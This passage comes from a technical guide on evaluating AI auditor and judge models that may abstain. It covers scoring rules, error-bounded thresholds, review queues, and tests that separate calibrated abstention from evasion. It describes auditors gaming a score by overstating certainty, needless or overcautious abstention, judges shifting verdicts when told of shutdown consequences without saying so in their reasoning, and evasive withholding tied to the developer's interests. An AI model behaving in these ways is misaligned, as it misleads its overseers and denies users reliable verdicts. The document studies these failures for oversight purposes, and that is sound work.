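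The models are old and were not given the scoring rule. The table re-scores fixed answers, so it can't show how the models would have ranked if they had been given p* and had adjusted their answers to it.

For auditing, the rule needs separate penalties for misses and false alarms. The auditor in the 200-case example is right in 115 of its 130 verdicts, or 88.5%, so it would score higher than constant abstention under Ravikumar's rule at any p* below 0.885. But if the penalties are 20 for a miss, 2 for a false alarm and 1 for a referral, constant abstention does better on the same cases, with an average penalty of 1.00 per case compared with the auditor's 1.40. The two results differ because 10 of the auditor's 15 errors are misses. With separate penalties, a single value of p* no longer describes the rule, and a published range would have to vary both penalties.

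An auditor that never gives a verdict can top this ranking when no other auditor is accurate enough to reach p*. That ranking may be right for a user who weighs errors and abstentions this way, but it doesn't measure the auditor's skill. A developer could also publish only the value of p* that suits its product. Publishing results for the whole range of p* prevents this, and including the abstention rate shows when the top-ranked auditor has given no verdicts.

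### Scoring stated probabilities

Scores based on verdicts discard some of the auditor's information. With thresholds of 5% and 50%, an auditor abstains whether its estimated probability of a flaw is 6% or 49%. If it reports that probability, users can apply their own thresholds. A user who sets the penalty for a miss at 100 instead of 20 would clear only targets below 1%, and would not need to rerun the audit.

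This works only if the auditor has no reason to misstate its probabilities. A scoring rule is strictly proper if an auditor gets its best expected score only by stating the probability it believes. The two best-known rules are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. If q is the stated probability of a flaw and lower scores are better, they are:

| Rule | Score if the target is flawed | Score if it is clean |
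|---|---|---|
| Brier | (1 − q)² | q² |
| Logarithmic | −ln q | −ln(1 − q) |

An auditor that believes the probability is p expects a Brier score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on q, so the auditor minimizes its expected score by setting q equal to p. If its probability is 30% and it reports 30%, its expected score is 0.21. If it reports 0% instead, its expected score is 0.30. The expected logarithmic score is also lowest at q = p.

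The Brier and logarithmic rules penalize confident misses differently. If a target is flawed, an auditor that gave it a 2% chance of a flaw gets a Brier score of 0.960, and one that gave it 0.1% gets 0.998. Their logarithmic scores are 3.9 and 6.9. The logarithmic rule is therefore better at exposing an auditor that is far too sure its targets are clean. But if an auditor states 0% for even one flawed target, its average logarithmic score is infinite, so testers should set a minimum probability before the test.

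The Brier score is also less suited to audits in which misses do much more harm than false alarms. It is equivalent to making an auditor that can't abstain report a finding whenever its stated probability of a problem exceeds a cut-off, then averaging the harm from its errors equally over all cut-offs from 0% to 100%. Cut-offs below 10% are right when a miss is more than nine times as harmful as a false alarm, but they get only a tenth of the weight. An auditor can therefore have a better Brier score than another and still make more harmful errors for a user who needs such a low cut-off.

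Probability scores need a baseline too. An auditor that gives the base rate b as its probability for every target gets a Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 at a base rate of 50% but about 0.02 at 2%. At a 2% base rate, an auditor can therefore get a seemingly excellent score without examining anything.

An auditor can improve its expected score by choosing which cases count, though not by misstating a probability. Ravikumar warns that scores computed only on committed answers favour systems that commit only when they are confident. Suppose an auditor states 1% for 50 clean targets and 50% for another 50 that it can't judge. Its Brier score over all 100 is about 0.125. If it abstains on the hard 50 and the score excludes them, its score improves to 0.0001. Ravikumar recommends comparing systems only at the same coverage. Testers can also require a probability for every case, including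 those on which the auditor abstains.

If an auditor reports both a probability and an output, testers can check whether the two are consistent. An auditor that gives a 1% chance of a flaw and then abstains is not following the 5% threshold, even if its Brier score is good.

### The Distributional Correctness Score

A probability for every case still doesn't show how much weight the auditor puts on not knowing. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes a score that treats "I don't know" as one of the answers. The model divides 100% between the right answer, the wrong answers and "I don't know", and the score is

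DCS = (a × P(right) − w × P(wrong)) × (1 − P(don't know))

where a and w set the reward for being right and the penalty for being wrong. Both are 1 by default, which gives a range from −1 to 1, with 0 for complete abstention. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, the default formula simplifies to P(right)² − P(wrong)².

Burns compares two models that both assign 40% probability to the right answer. The first assigns 59% to wrong answers and 1% to "I don't know", and scores −0.19. The second assigns 21% to wrong answers and 39% to "I don't know", and scores 0.12. Both models have the same accuracy, since the right answer is the most likely one for each.

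Burns applied the score to six fairly small models on 12 benchmarks. On half of the benchmarks, all six had negative average scores. The highest average was 0.19, for a model that answered 67.8% of the same questions correctly. Its score was low because it put a lot of probability on wrong answers, even though its top answer was usually right.

The score is deliberately not a proper scoring rule. Burns argues that benchmark questions have fixed answers, so asking a model for calibrated frequencies makes little sense. This argument is weaker for audits. A target is also either flawed or clean, but the auditor doesn't know which, and the user needs the auditor's honest probability to decide whether to clear the target or refer it.

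An auditor can raise its expected score by exaggerating. Suppose it believes there is a 60% chance of a flaw:

| What it states | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 60% flawed, 40% clean | 0.04 |
| 60% flawed, 40% "I don't know" | 0.07 |
| 100% "I don't know" | 0 |
| 100% flawed | **0.20** |

With two verdicts and the default weights, an auditor with any belief other than exactly 50% scores highest by claiming certainty, so the score never rewards abstention for its own sake. Setting w to 3 makes abstention the best choice below 75% confidence, but claiming certainty is still best above that level. Burns uses this setting as an example, although the formal definition of the score requires w to be no larger than a.

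Tuning an auditor on this score would therefore teach it to state only 0% or 100%, which would remove the information the score was designed to capture. The score is safer as a diagnostic for auditors that nobody has tuned on it. Even then, testers need the model's internal probability for each possible answer, which an auditor that returns only text doesn't supply.

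## Setting an abstention threshold and referring cases to people

Cost-based thresholds work only if the auditor's stated probabilities are accurate. A user who doubts those probabilities can instead use labelled cases to choose a confidence cut-off that very probably keeps the error rate among accepted verdicts below a target. This approach is called selective evaluation.

### The procedure

1. Obtain an uncertainty score for each verdict.
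2. Run the auditor on a calibration set, which is a sample of the targets it will meet in use, and label each verdict right or wrong.
3. For each candidate threshold, calculate an upper bound on the error rate among the verdicts it would accept. Choose the loosest threshold whose bound meets the target.
4. Check the error rate on fresh labelled cases.
5. In use, accept the verdicts that pass and send the rest to further search or to a person.

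The uncertainty score can be the probability the model assigns to its verdict, the confidence it states, or the agreement between repeated runs. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) found that the first two overstated how often language-model judges correctly predicted which of two texts people would prefer. Jung, Brahman and Choi instead prompted the judge with sample preferences from several annotators in turn and averaged the results. For GPT-4-turbo on one dataset, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 22 percentage points to about 10. The error bound still holds with a poor score, but coverage falls because wrong verdicts are mixed with right ones at every confidence level.

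Suppose the auditor in the 200-case example attaches a confidence to each of its 130 verdicts, and the user wants an error rate of at most 10%:

| Lowest confidence accepted | Verdicts | Errors | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 40 | 0 | 0% | 7.2% |
| 95% | 70 | 2 | 2.9% | 8.7% |
| 90% | 95 | 5 | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| Any | 130 | 15 | 11.5% | 17.2% |

The bound, calculated with the Clopper–Pearson method, is the error rate at which the auditor would have only a 5% chance of making as few errors as it did. The user tests the thresholds from strictest to loosest, stops at the first failure, and keeps the last threshold that passed. Here that means accepting only verdicts with at least 95% confidence, and coverage falls from 65% to 35%.

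Testing thresholds in a fixed order avoids a penalty for trying several. The user can end up with a threshold that is too loose only if the first one in the list whose true error rate exceeds the target passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. This limit holds only if the user fixes the list before seeing the calibration results.

A user who looked only at the observed error rate would have accepted the 90% threshold. Thresholds chosen this way often miss their target. In one of Jung and colleagues' experiments, the target was 90% agreement with people, and GPT-4-turbo with a threshold set on the observed rate reached it in 47.5% of 1,000 random splits of the data. The full method, which used the bound and passed low-confidence cases from cheaper models to stronger ones, reached it in 90.8%.

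In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) found a similar difference for models that return a score for a yes-or-no decision instead of text. Thresholds set on the observed error rate exceeded the target in 51.7% of the settings where the test could measure them, compared with 7.8% for thresholds chosen with a bound. The bounded method was much more cautious and found no acceptable threshold in 129 of 282 settings.

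A user who has applied a bound still needs to check the threshold on fresh cases. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026), one set of judges reached the target agreement in 94.8% of runs on one dataset but only 51.6% on another. If the check fails and the user adjusts the threshold until those same cases pass, they become part of the calibration set, and the user needs new cases for the next check.

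### How many labelled verdicts

If the true error rate is r, the chance that n independent verdicts are all right is (1 − r)ⁿ. To bound the rate below 5% with 95% confidence, an error-free run must have no more than a 5% chance of occurring at a rate of 5%:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

The user therefore needs 59 verdicts without an error. Each error raises the number:

| Errors found | Verdicts needed for a 10% target | For a 5% target | For a 1% target |
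|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

These bounds are one-sided, so they differ slightly from the Wilson intervals given earlier for clean cases. They are also based on the number of accepted verdicts, not the number of cases, so at 35% coverage the user would have to label about 169 cases to get 59 accepted verdicts.

Searching freely among many thresholds takes more data. In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) divide the permitted chance of failure equally among all the thresholds they search. With 200 thresholds and 90% confidence overall, a 5% error target requires 149 error-free verdicts, compared with 45 for a single threshold fixed in advance.

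If a model labels the calibration set, its mistakes carry over into the bound. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) addresses this by having people label a small sample, estimating the model's true-positive and false-positive rates from it, and building both rates into the test.

### Searching before abstaining

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* adds a search step before abstention. A judge model decides whether another model's answer to a factual question is correct, without seeing a reference answer. If the judge's uncertainty is below a first threshold, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise, the system searches the web, gives the judge the top three results and asks again. It accepts the second verdict if the judge's uncertainty is below a second threshold. If not, the judge abstains.

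The study covered four sets of 2,000 questions, two answering models and four judges. In each of 100 random splits, half of the questions served for calibration and half for testing. With a 20% error target and Qwen3-8B both answering and judging, coverage was:

| Questions | No search | With search | With search, corrected for choosing the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% |
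| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% | 5% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 30% |

For any pair of thresholds fixed beforehand, the true error rate is guaranteed to lie below the calculated bound with 95% confidence. The guarantee still holds when a case goes through two stages, because the scores and thresholds fully determine which verdict stands. But in the main experiments, the pair with the highest coverage was chosen after the calibration data had been examined, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to the "with search" column. The last column shows coverage after correcting for that choice. The correction is stricter than necessary because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same cases, so the best coverage with a valid guarantee probably lies between the two columns.

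The average error rate stayed at or below the target for every combination of judge, answering model and dataset. Individual splits may still have exceeded the target, which matters to a user who will calibrate only once. A smaller language model labeled each answer by comparing it with reference answers, so the measured errors are disagreements with that model.

Some of the gain attributed to searching may come from the second prompt. On HotpotQA, coverage was 5% with the first prompt, 57% with the second prompt when it contained no search results, and 74% when it contained real ones. Even with search, no judge in the main experiments covered more than 21% of any dataset at a 5% error target. A better uncertainty score helped in some cases. When the researchers trained an add-on to the Qwen3-8B judge to predict whether its verdicts were right, coverage at that target rose from 0% to 71%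 on PopQA, but it was 2% or less on the other three datasets.

More calibration data also raised coverage. With 200 labelled questions and a 20% target, the Qwen3-8B judge covered 55% of HotpotQA. Coverage rose to 74% with 1,000 questions and 77% with 1,500.

### A threshold tested on real experiments

The company Squoosh tested a judge against A/B test results, which don't depend on a labeller's opinion. In an A/B test, a website shows two versions of a page to different visitors and measures which version leads to more sales or sign-ups. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict the winner from screenshots, with up to 20 votes on each test.

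Before the main check, the company fixed a rule that the judge would name a winner only if the votes were unanimous. On 109 held-out tests, the judge named a winner in 33 (30.3% coverage) and was right in 25 of those (75.8%). Version B had won 31 of the 33, so always answering B would have been right 93.9% of the time. The judge chose A six times and was wrong each time, and it chose B in both tests that A had won. Its kappa was −0.10, slightly worse than chance.

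Dooskin calls the result inconclusive because the plan required about 140 predictions to confirm any skill. The result is still a reason for caution about using unanimity to measure uncertainty. An earlier run was also unanimous on 31 of the same tests, and the two runs agreed on all 31. Repeated votes from one model can repeat the same mistake, and Dooskin estimates that 16 votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. The company had not derived its rule from an error bound. By the Clopper–Pearson method, 8 errors in 33 predictions are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 40%.

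A looser rule did better, with 49% coverage and a kappa of 0.31 on tests with statistically significant outcomes. But Dooskin chose that rule after examining four thresholds on the same data and labels the finding exploratory. The paper also evaluates the company's own product, another reason to wait for a larger test with the rule fixed in advance.

### Why misses and false alarms need separate bounds

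An auditor can meet an error guarantee without finding anything. At a 2% base rate, an auditor that clears every target makes about 20 errors in a calibration set of 1,000. The upper bound on its error rate is 2.9%, well below a 5% limit, and its coverage is 100%.

If 2% of targets are flawed, the auditor that clears everything also meets a 5% limit on the share of flawed targets among those it clears, which is the measure Messoudi and Mansar use. Its failure shows up in its miss rate, which is 100%.

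*Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (Kalan, Deng and Hamidi, 2026) sets a separate limit on each of the two kinds of error, then minimises abstention. In an audit, the limits would apply to the miss rate and the false-positive rate. Abstentions would count towards the total in both rates but not as errors, so an auditor that always abstained would meet both limits. This is why the method also has to minimise abstention. Two auditors that meet the same limits can be compared on how many flaws they report.

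In the 200-case example, the auditor misses 10 of 100 flawed cases and raises false alarms on 5 of 100 clean ones. The 95% upper bounds on these rates are about 16% and 10%. If a user wants 95% confidence that both bounds hold, each bound needs 97.5% confidence. Showing that both rates are at most 5% then requires 72 flawed cases without a miss and 72 clean cases without a false alarm.

Flawed cases are the hardest to collect. At a 2% base rate, a random sample would need about 3,600 targets to include 72 flawed ones. Planting flaws reduces the number of targets needed, but the bound then applies to planted flaws, and real ones may be harder to find.

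### When the guarantee lapses

The guarantee assumes that later targets come from the same population as the calibration set. Zhou and Wang tested violations of this assumption with six simulated groups that differed in base rate and in how well the score separated errors from correct results. When both calibration and test cases came from all six groups, thresholds with a valid bound exceeded the error target in at most 1% of trials. When calibration used three groups and testing used the other three, these thresholds exceeded the target in 9% to 30% of trials, although the guarantee allowed only 10%.

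Choosing the strictest threshold that any calibration group required brought the failures back within 10%. But for one bound with a 10% target, it cut coverage from 62% to 2%. It also offers no guarantee for a group that differs from all those in the calibration set.

A change in the base rate can break the guarantee even if the auditor performs just as well as before on both flawed and clean targets. In the 200-case example, 11.5% of the auditor's verdicts are wrong when half of the targets are flawed, and 14.5% are wrong when 80% are flawed, because the auditor misses flawed targets at a higher rate than it wrongly flags clean ones. Separate limits on the miss rate and the false-alarm rate would still hold, provided the mix of cases among flawed targets and among clean targets stays the same.

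A new prompt or model version also requires recalibration, since either can change the verdicts and how accurate they are at a given confidence. In the backtest study described earlier, adding one sentence to the prompt removed ten false positives. Some changes are harmless. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* repeated its web searches about three months later, and although many of the results had changed, average error rates stayed below their targets. Users can find out whether a change mattered by continuing to label a random sample of accepted verdicts.

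### When reviewers run out of time

An error guarantee covers only accepted verdicts. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* flags the remaining cases for human review, but the study excluded them and nobody reviewed them. In practice, someone would have to spend time reviewing those cases.

Suppose the auditor in the 200-case example examines 1,000 targets a week, 10% of them flawed, and reviewers have time for 100 referrals:

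| | Flawed | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor abstains | 40 | 270 | 310 |
| Reviewers examine a random 100 | 13 | 87 | 100 |
| Nobody examines | 27 | 183 | 210 |

The auditor wrongly clears 10 flawed targets, and another 27 remain unexamined in the queue. If the organisation releases unreviewed targets by default, all 37 flawed targets get through without a warning, and the auditor's miss rate excludes 27 of them. If it blocks unreviewed targets by default, it holds up 183 clean ones. Messoudi and Mansar study the blocking policy for systems with no reviewer. At a 5% error target, they could certify a threshold for only 10 of 47 combinations of model and dataset. A system using any of the other 37 combinations would have to block everything.

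Better uncertainty scores can shorten the queue only up to a point. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives a minimum abstention rate. If a system is wrong on a share μ of all cases and the target is α, then even a score that identified every error would have to withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the cases. With a 24% error rate and a 10% target, that is 15.6%, or 156 referrals for every 1,000 targets. Real scores also withhold some correct verdicts, so the queue will usually be longer.

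A team can use this minimum to estimate reviewing time before choosing a target. If the queue is still too long, the team can audit fewer targets, hire more reviewers or accept more errors by loosening the threshold, in which case it would need to recalculate the bound. Reviewers can reduce the harm from a backlog by starting with the cases most likely to contain a serious flaw. The audit report should list unexamined referrals separately, because neither the auditor nor a person has cleared them.

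## Telling calibrated abstention from evasion

Abstention helps users only if the auditor abstains on cases it would probably have got wrong. Testers can check this by rerunning the auditor on the cases it abstained on, with instructions that require a verdict, and comparing its accuracy there with its accuracy on the cases it originally answered.

Suppose auditors A and B examine the same 200 cases and each abstains on 60. When forced to answer everything, each is right on 166, or 83%:

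| Auditor | Right among the 140 answered | Right among the 60 withheld | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 133 (95%) | 33 (55%) | 5.0% |
| B | 117 (84%) | 49 (82%) | 16.4% |

The two auditors have the same abstention rate and the same forced accuracy, but only A abstains disproportionately on cases it would get wrong. Each would make 34 errors if it answered everything. A's abstentions keep 27 of those errors from the user, and B's keep 11. Abstaining on 60 cases chosen at random would keep back about 10 errors.

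B's error rate is 2 percentage points higher on the withheld cases than on the answered ones. With so few cases, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −10 to +13 points, so B may be only slightly better than chance at withholding the cases it would get wrong, or no better at all.

### The risk–coverage curve

A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk (the error rate among accepted verdicts) against coverage (the share of cases accepted). To draw one, testers rank the cases by the auditor's confidence and calculate the error rate among the most confident verdicts. They then recalculate it as they lower the confidence threshold, until every case is included and the error rate equals the forced error rate, here 17%.

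Reducing coverage from 100% to 70% lowers risk from 17% to 5% for A and to 16.4% for B. Random abstention would keep risk flat at 17%. A perfect ranking would put the 34 errors last, so its risk would fall to zero at 83% coverage and remain zero below that.

An auditor that gives no confidence scores provides only two points on the curve, one with abstention allowed and one without. Plotting the rest requires a confidence score for every case, including the withheld ones. Two auditors' curves can also cross, because an auditor may choose well which cases to answer at 70% coverage and still make errors among its most confident verdicts. A comparison should therefore use the coverage users expect.

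*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compares two ways of abstaining at equal coverage by counting the correct answers each one withholds. B withholds 49 correct verdicts and A withholds 33, a difference of 16 over 60 abstentions, or 0.27 per abstention. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models on factual questions, comparing each model's own abstentions with withholding the answers it rated least likely to be correct when shown them again in a new chat. On average, the models' own abstentions withheld 0.07 more correct answers per abstention, but the difference ranged from −0.29 to +0.19 across the 12 versions.

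Moon also found that the average depended on how the analysis treated answers that changed between prompts, with 0.01 under one check and 0.15 under another. Any forced-answer test has this weakness, because an auditor forced to answer may give a different verdict from the one it would have given in the original run. Repeating the forced run shows how stable the verdicts are.

Forced accuracy also needs a baseline. If 49 of B's 60 withheld cases are clean, B could get 49 right by reporting no finding every time, without reading any of them. Separate results for flawed and clean cases would expose this.

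Whether an abstention was right also depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be compared with an abstention. If the instructions ask for 90% confidence, B is correct to abstain on cases it would get right 82% of the time, but it is wrong to answer the other 140, where its accuracy is only slightly higher. If they ask for 75%, most of the 60 abstentions are probably needless.

### What else could explain B's abstentions

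B's results show that its abstentions are badly placed, but they don't show why. B may abstain at random. The prompt may make abstention an attractive answer whatever the case contains. B may be too cautious, or it may have been unable to open a file it needed. Each explanation predicts different results:

| Explanation | Accuracy when forced to answer withheld cases | Other predicted result |
|---|---|---|
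| Calibrated abstention | Below the confidence target | Abstains more as the stated penalty for errors rises |
| Random abstention | Same as on answered cases | Abstains on different cases when rerun |
| Prompt effect | Often high enough to answer | Abstention changes with the wording or answer format, whatever the penalty |
| Excessive caution | Above the confidence target | Abstention falls when the penalty falls, but stays higher than the costs justify |
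| Missing access | Close to guessing | Gives correct verdicts once it has the evidence |
| Evasion | High enough to answer | Reasoning reaches a verdict that the output omits, or abstention changes with incentives unrelated to error |

Some of these explanations already look less likely for B. An auditor whose confidence predicted its errors, but whose threshold was too high, would still withhold its weakest verdicts, so errors would be more common among the withheld verdicts than among the ones it gave. Excessive caution could explain B's abstentions only if B's confidence poorly predicts its errors, or if B is cautious about something else, such as long files. Missing access could explain them only if the forced run restored the access or if B could do well by guessing.

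Rerunning the 60 cases three times under the original prompt tests whether the abstentions are random. An auditor that abstained at random on 30% of cases would abstain all three times on about 2 of the 60 (0.3³ is 2.7%). If B abstains all three times on 40, something about those cases causes it to abstain. More than one explanation may apply, so testers should record the result for each case as well as the overall rates.

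### Forcing an answer

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, measured the effect of offering "Unknown" as an extra answer in the prompt. They gave three commercial models 1,000 true/false questions from two logic datasets, all answerable, about whether a conclusion followed from stated premises. They also gave the models 2,000 four-option questions on science, medicine and other subjects.

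When "Unknown" was added as an extra option, the models chose it on 34.5% of the true/false questions, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. On the four-option questions, no model chose it more than 7.4% of the time on any dataset. When Ling and colleagues replaced the word "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose the random word nearly as often. In one response, a model wrote that it was using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

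On 66.1% of the questions where a model had abstained, it abstained again in all three reruns, compared with about 8% expected by chance. Abstentions also became more common as the number of steps in the proof increased.

Ling and colleagues then removed the option and reran the questions on which the models had abstained. Accuracy ranged from 52.5% to 83.4% across the six combinations of model and dataset, and was 66.1% overall. Guessing would score 50%. If a model either knows the answer or tosses a coin, and α is the share it knows, then

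forced accuracy = α + (1 − α)/2, so α = 2 × forced accuracy − 1

This gives 32% for the whole study. By the same formula, A could answer 10% of its withheld cases without guessing, and B could answer 63%. But a model with 66% confidence in every answer would have the same forced accuracy as one that could answer 32% of the cases without guessing and guessed on the rest. Someone who needs 75% confidence would want the first model to abstain on every case.

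The lowest figure, 52.5%, is for GPT-5.4-nano on the harder dataset, where it abstained on 69.4% of the questions. Ling and colleagues call this the clearest case against genuine uncertainty, because the model abstained on more questions than it had answered correctly when it could not abstain. But when the model was forced to answer the questions it had abstained on, its accuracy was indistinguishable from guessing, which suggests that its uncertainty was genuine.

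The published figures also allow a risk–coverage comparison. The models were wrong on about 21% of the true/false questions when they had no option to abstain, and on about 9% of those they answered when they had one. The error rate fell for every model on both datasets, so these abstentions were better targeted at errors than B's are, although the models also withheld many correct answers.

Ling and colleagues respond to the claim that such abstention is still a useful signal. They accept that the models chose "Unknown" much more often when it was the right answer (85.1%) than when it was not (34.5%). But they argue that a signal that is 34.5% on one type of question and at most 7.4% on another "cannot serve as a stable calibration target", because a system using it would mistake the effect of the format for uncertainty.

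The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format, because the two types contain different questions. When Ling and colleagues gave the true/false questions lettered options, the abstention rate changed by at most 6.3 percentage points, so the questions themselves may account for most of the gap. In both logic datasets, "Unknown" is a possible answer meaning that the premises don't settle the conclusion. A model that fails to find a proof may choose it, wrongly, as the answer to the logic problem. That would explain why the models, when prompted for a reason, gave unanswerability as the reason for at least 94.6% of these abstentions. Removing the option also reveals that an answer exists, which may help the model find it.

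The reply still supports testing an auditor on the kind of case it will audit, with the answer options it will have, because an abstention rate measured on one kind of task may not apply to another.

### Changing the answer format

Changing the format but keeping the same cases avoids this problem. Moon told models to answer only if they were at least 75% likely to be right, then added one line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain". Average abstention on the same 500 questions rose from 20% to 91%. Even with no confidence target in the prompt, adding the line raised average abstention from 4% to 54%.

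Other wording changes also had large effects. Two paraphrases of the same 75% rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. In a separate experiment, Moon trained one model to abstain when its estimated chance of being right was below the stated target. At a 75% target, the model answered 1% of the questions. After Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, it answered at least 93%.

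An auditor whose abstention rate changes this much is responding largely to the prompt. The cases it abstains on may still be its weakest, as they partly were in Ling and colleagues' study, so testers need to measure selective risk under each format. They also need to check whether the new format changed only how the auditor expresses abstention. In Moon's study, many abstentions without the extra line were vague replies that a simple search for phrases such as "I abstain" would have missed.

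### Changing the stated penalty

An auditor that follows a confidence target should abstain more when errors carry a larger penalty. If it abstains on a case at a low target, it should also abstain on that case at a higher one.

Most of the models in Moon's study did not abstain more when the target rose. Raising it from 50% to 90% lowered average abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the format line in the prompt and by 5.5 points without it, although abstention should have risen or stayed the same. Across five targets, the models made inconsistent decisions, such as abstaining at 50% but answering at 90%, on between 1.4% and 40.1% of questions, depending on the model.

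A flat abstention rate doesn't prove that a model ignores the target. As Moon notes, a model that gave nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right should abstain at every target from 50% up. But that belief would have been too pessimistic for these models. Moon calculated how often their answers were correct at each level of self-rated confidence, then used those rates to apply the 50% target from outside the model. This left 46% of the questions answered, 71% of them correctly. The models' own abstentions under the format line left only 7% answered.

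Other models do respond to the stated confidence threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) modelled the abstentions of Gemma 27B and found that both the model's confidence and the threshold predicted them. When its confidence was 80%, the model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of about 53.5%, whereas a calibrated model would be equally likely to do either at a threshold of 80%. This fits excessive caution, because the model responds to the threshold but abstains too soon.

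Models can also answer when they should abstain. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers until it far exceeded the reward for right ones. The models' stated confidence stayed the same and they kept answering, even though they should have abstained on many questions at those penalties.

The size and age of the models limit how far these results apply. Moon's main tests used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. According to Moon, the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' case study did abstain more as the target rose, but at targets of 75% and 90%, all four still scored lower than a policy of always abstaining.

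### Supplying the missing evidence

If an auditor abstained because it couldn't see the relevant file, it should reach a correct verdict once it has the file. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, ran this kind of control. They wrote 750 questions about invented documents, each with the answer blacked out. When they restored the missing text in a separate test, the models answered nearly all the questions correctly. A general inability to find answers in a document therefore can't explain the models' caution on the blacked-out versions.

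Testers could do the same with B's 60 cases. They should check the logs to see which files B opened, supply any that it missed, and rerun it. Since any change to the prompt may affect abstention, a comparison run should add an irrelevant file of similar length. If B gives correct verdicts only when it receives the relevant file, it probably abstained because it lacked that file. If it had the file from the start and still abstained, something else caused the abstention.

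Some cases will turn out to be undecidable even with all the evidence the tester can supply, and the auditor was right to abstain on them. If it scored well on these cases when forced to answer, that would be due to luck or to a clue the tester overlooked.

### Reading the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If an auditor model reaches a verdict in its reasoning but abstains in its output, it may have withheld a conclusion.

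Ling and colleagues looked for this with a small language model that classified each piece of reasoning as supporting "true", "false" or neither. Among the abstentions, the reasoning pointed to the correct answer in 40.6% and to the opposite answer in 37.4%. Of the reasoning that favoured either side, 52.0% favoured the correct one, which chance could explain. The 40.6% figure therefore doesn't show that the models knew the answer, although it has been read that way. Ling and colleagues acknowledge this and base their argument on the forced answers instead.

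The classifier was also unreliable. On the prompts without the "Unknown" option, it failed to extract the correct answer from the reasoning in 34.4% of cases, although the models answered wrongly only about 21% of the time. Testers who want to claim that an auditor withheld a conclusion need people to read the reasoning, preferably people who don't know the final output or the right answer.

An auditor can state a clear verdict in its reasoning and still be justified in abstaining. It may propose a flaw, notice that the evidence is thin, and decide that 60% confidence isn't enough. A reader who stopped at the proposal would miss that the auditor then changed or qualified its conclusion, and would misjudge the abstention.

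Reasoning that contains no sign of a hidden motive is also weak evidence that there was none. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three AI judges to label 1,520 responses "safe" or "unsafe". In some runs, the prompt told the judges what would happen to the evaluated model, for example that low scores would lead to its permanent shutdown. For the one judge that wrote out its reasoning, the rate of "unsafe" verdicts on one set of borderline responses fell from 33.1% to 23.3% when the prompt mentioned the consequences of high scores. A keyword search of this judge's reasoning in all 4,560 judgements made under prompts that described consequences found no mention of them.

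The search could have missed a paraphrase. The drop from 33.1% to 23.3% was also the largest change in the main results, where the average change was about 3 percentage points. The direction of the effect depended on the dataset. On one safety benchmark, HarmBench, verdicts became more lenient in 30 of the 36 combinations of judge, response type and consequence. On the other, WildGuard, they became more lenient in 16, became stricter in 13 and did not change in 7. Still, the experiment shows that testers can't rule out an influence on the verdict just because the reasoning never mentions it.

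### Confidence stated after an abstention

One shortcut is to ask the auditor how confident it was. An auditor that abstains and then reports 97% confidence seems to have withheld a verdict it was sure of.

Şenol and colleagues show why this inference fails. After each answer, they asked the model for its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, with instructions to report 0 if it had not given a substantive answer. The 14 models reported 0 after between 6.9% and 79.6% of their abstentions (median 35.6%). When they reported another value, most of the models usually gave 1, apparently as a yes-or-no flag, but Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 5 Sonnet mostly gave values such as 0.95 to 0.98. Şenol and colleagues think these values plausibly express confidence that abstaining was the right decision.

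The same confidence score can mean that the auditor was sure of its verdict or sure that it had no verdict. Averaging these scores across auditors would mix different quantities, so Şenol and colleagues exclude abstentions from their measure of calibration.

The tester can avoid the ambiguity by asking for the probability that the target has the stated flaw, because that question means the same thing whatever the auditor's output. The tester can then check the reply against the auditor's abstention thresholds.

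### When the word "evasive" is justified

A badly placed abstention is needless whatever caused it. Calling it evasive adds a claim about why the auditor abstained. B's 49 correct forced verdicts don't establish the reason, but two kinds of evidence can.

One sign of evasion is a withheld conclusion, where the auditor's reasoning or working notes contain a verdict, evidence that settles the case, and no later reason for doubt, yet the report abstains. A single example may be a slip in writing the final output. The case for evasion is much stronger if the same thing happens on repeated runs and independent readers agree on what the reasoning concluded.

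Evasion is a response to incentives unrelated to the chance or cost of error. To test for it, the tester keeps the target, the evidence and the scoring rule the same and changes only who gains from the result. For example, the tester might tell the auditor in half the runs that the target belongs to the auditor's own developer. Suppose 14 cases change from a verdict to an abstention when this statement is added, and 2 change the other way. If the statement had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4 times in 1,000.

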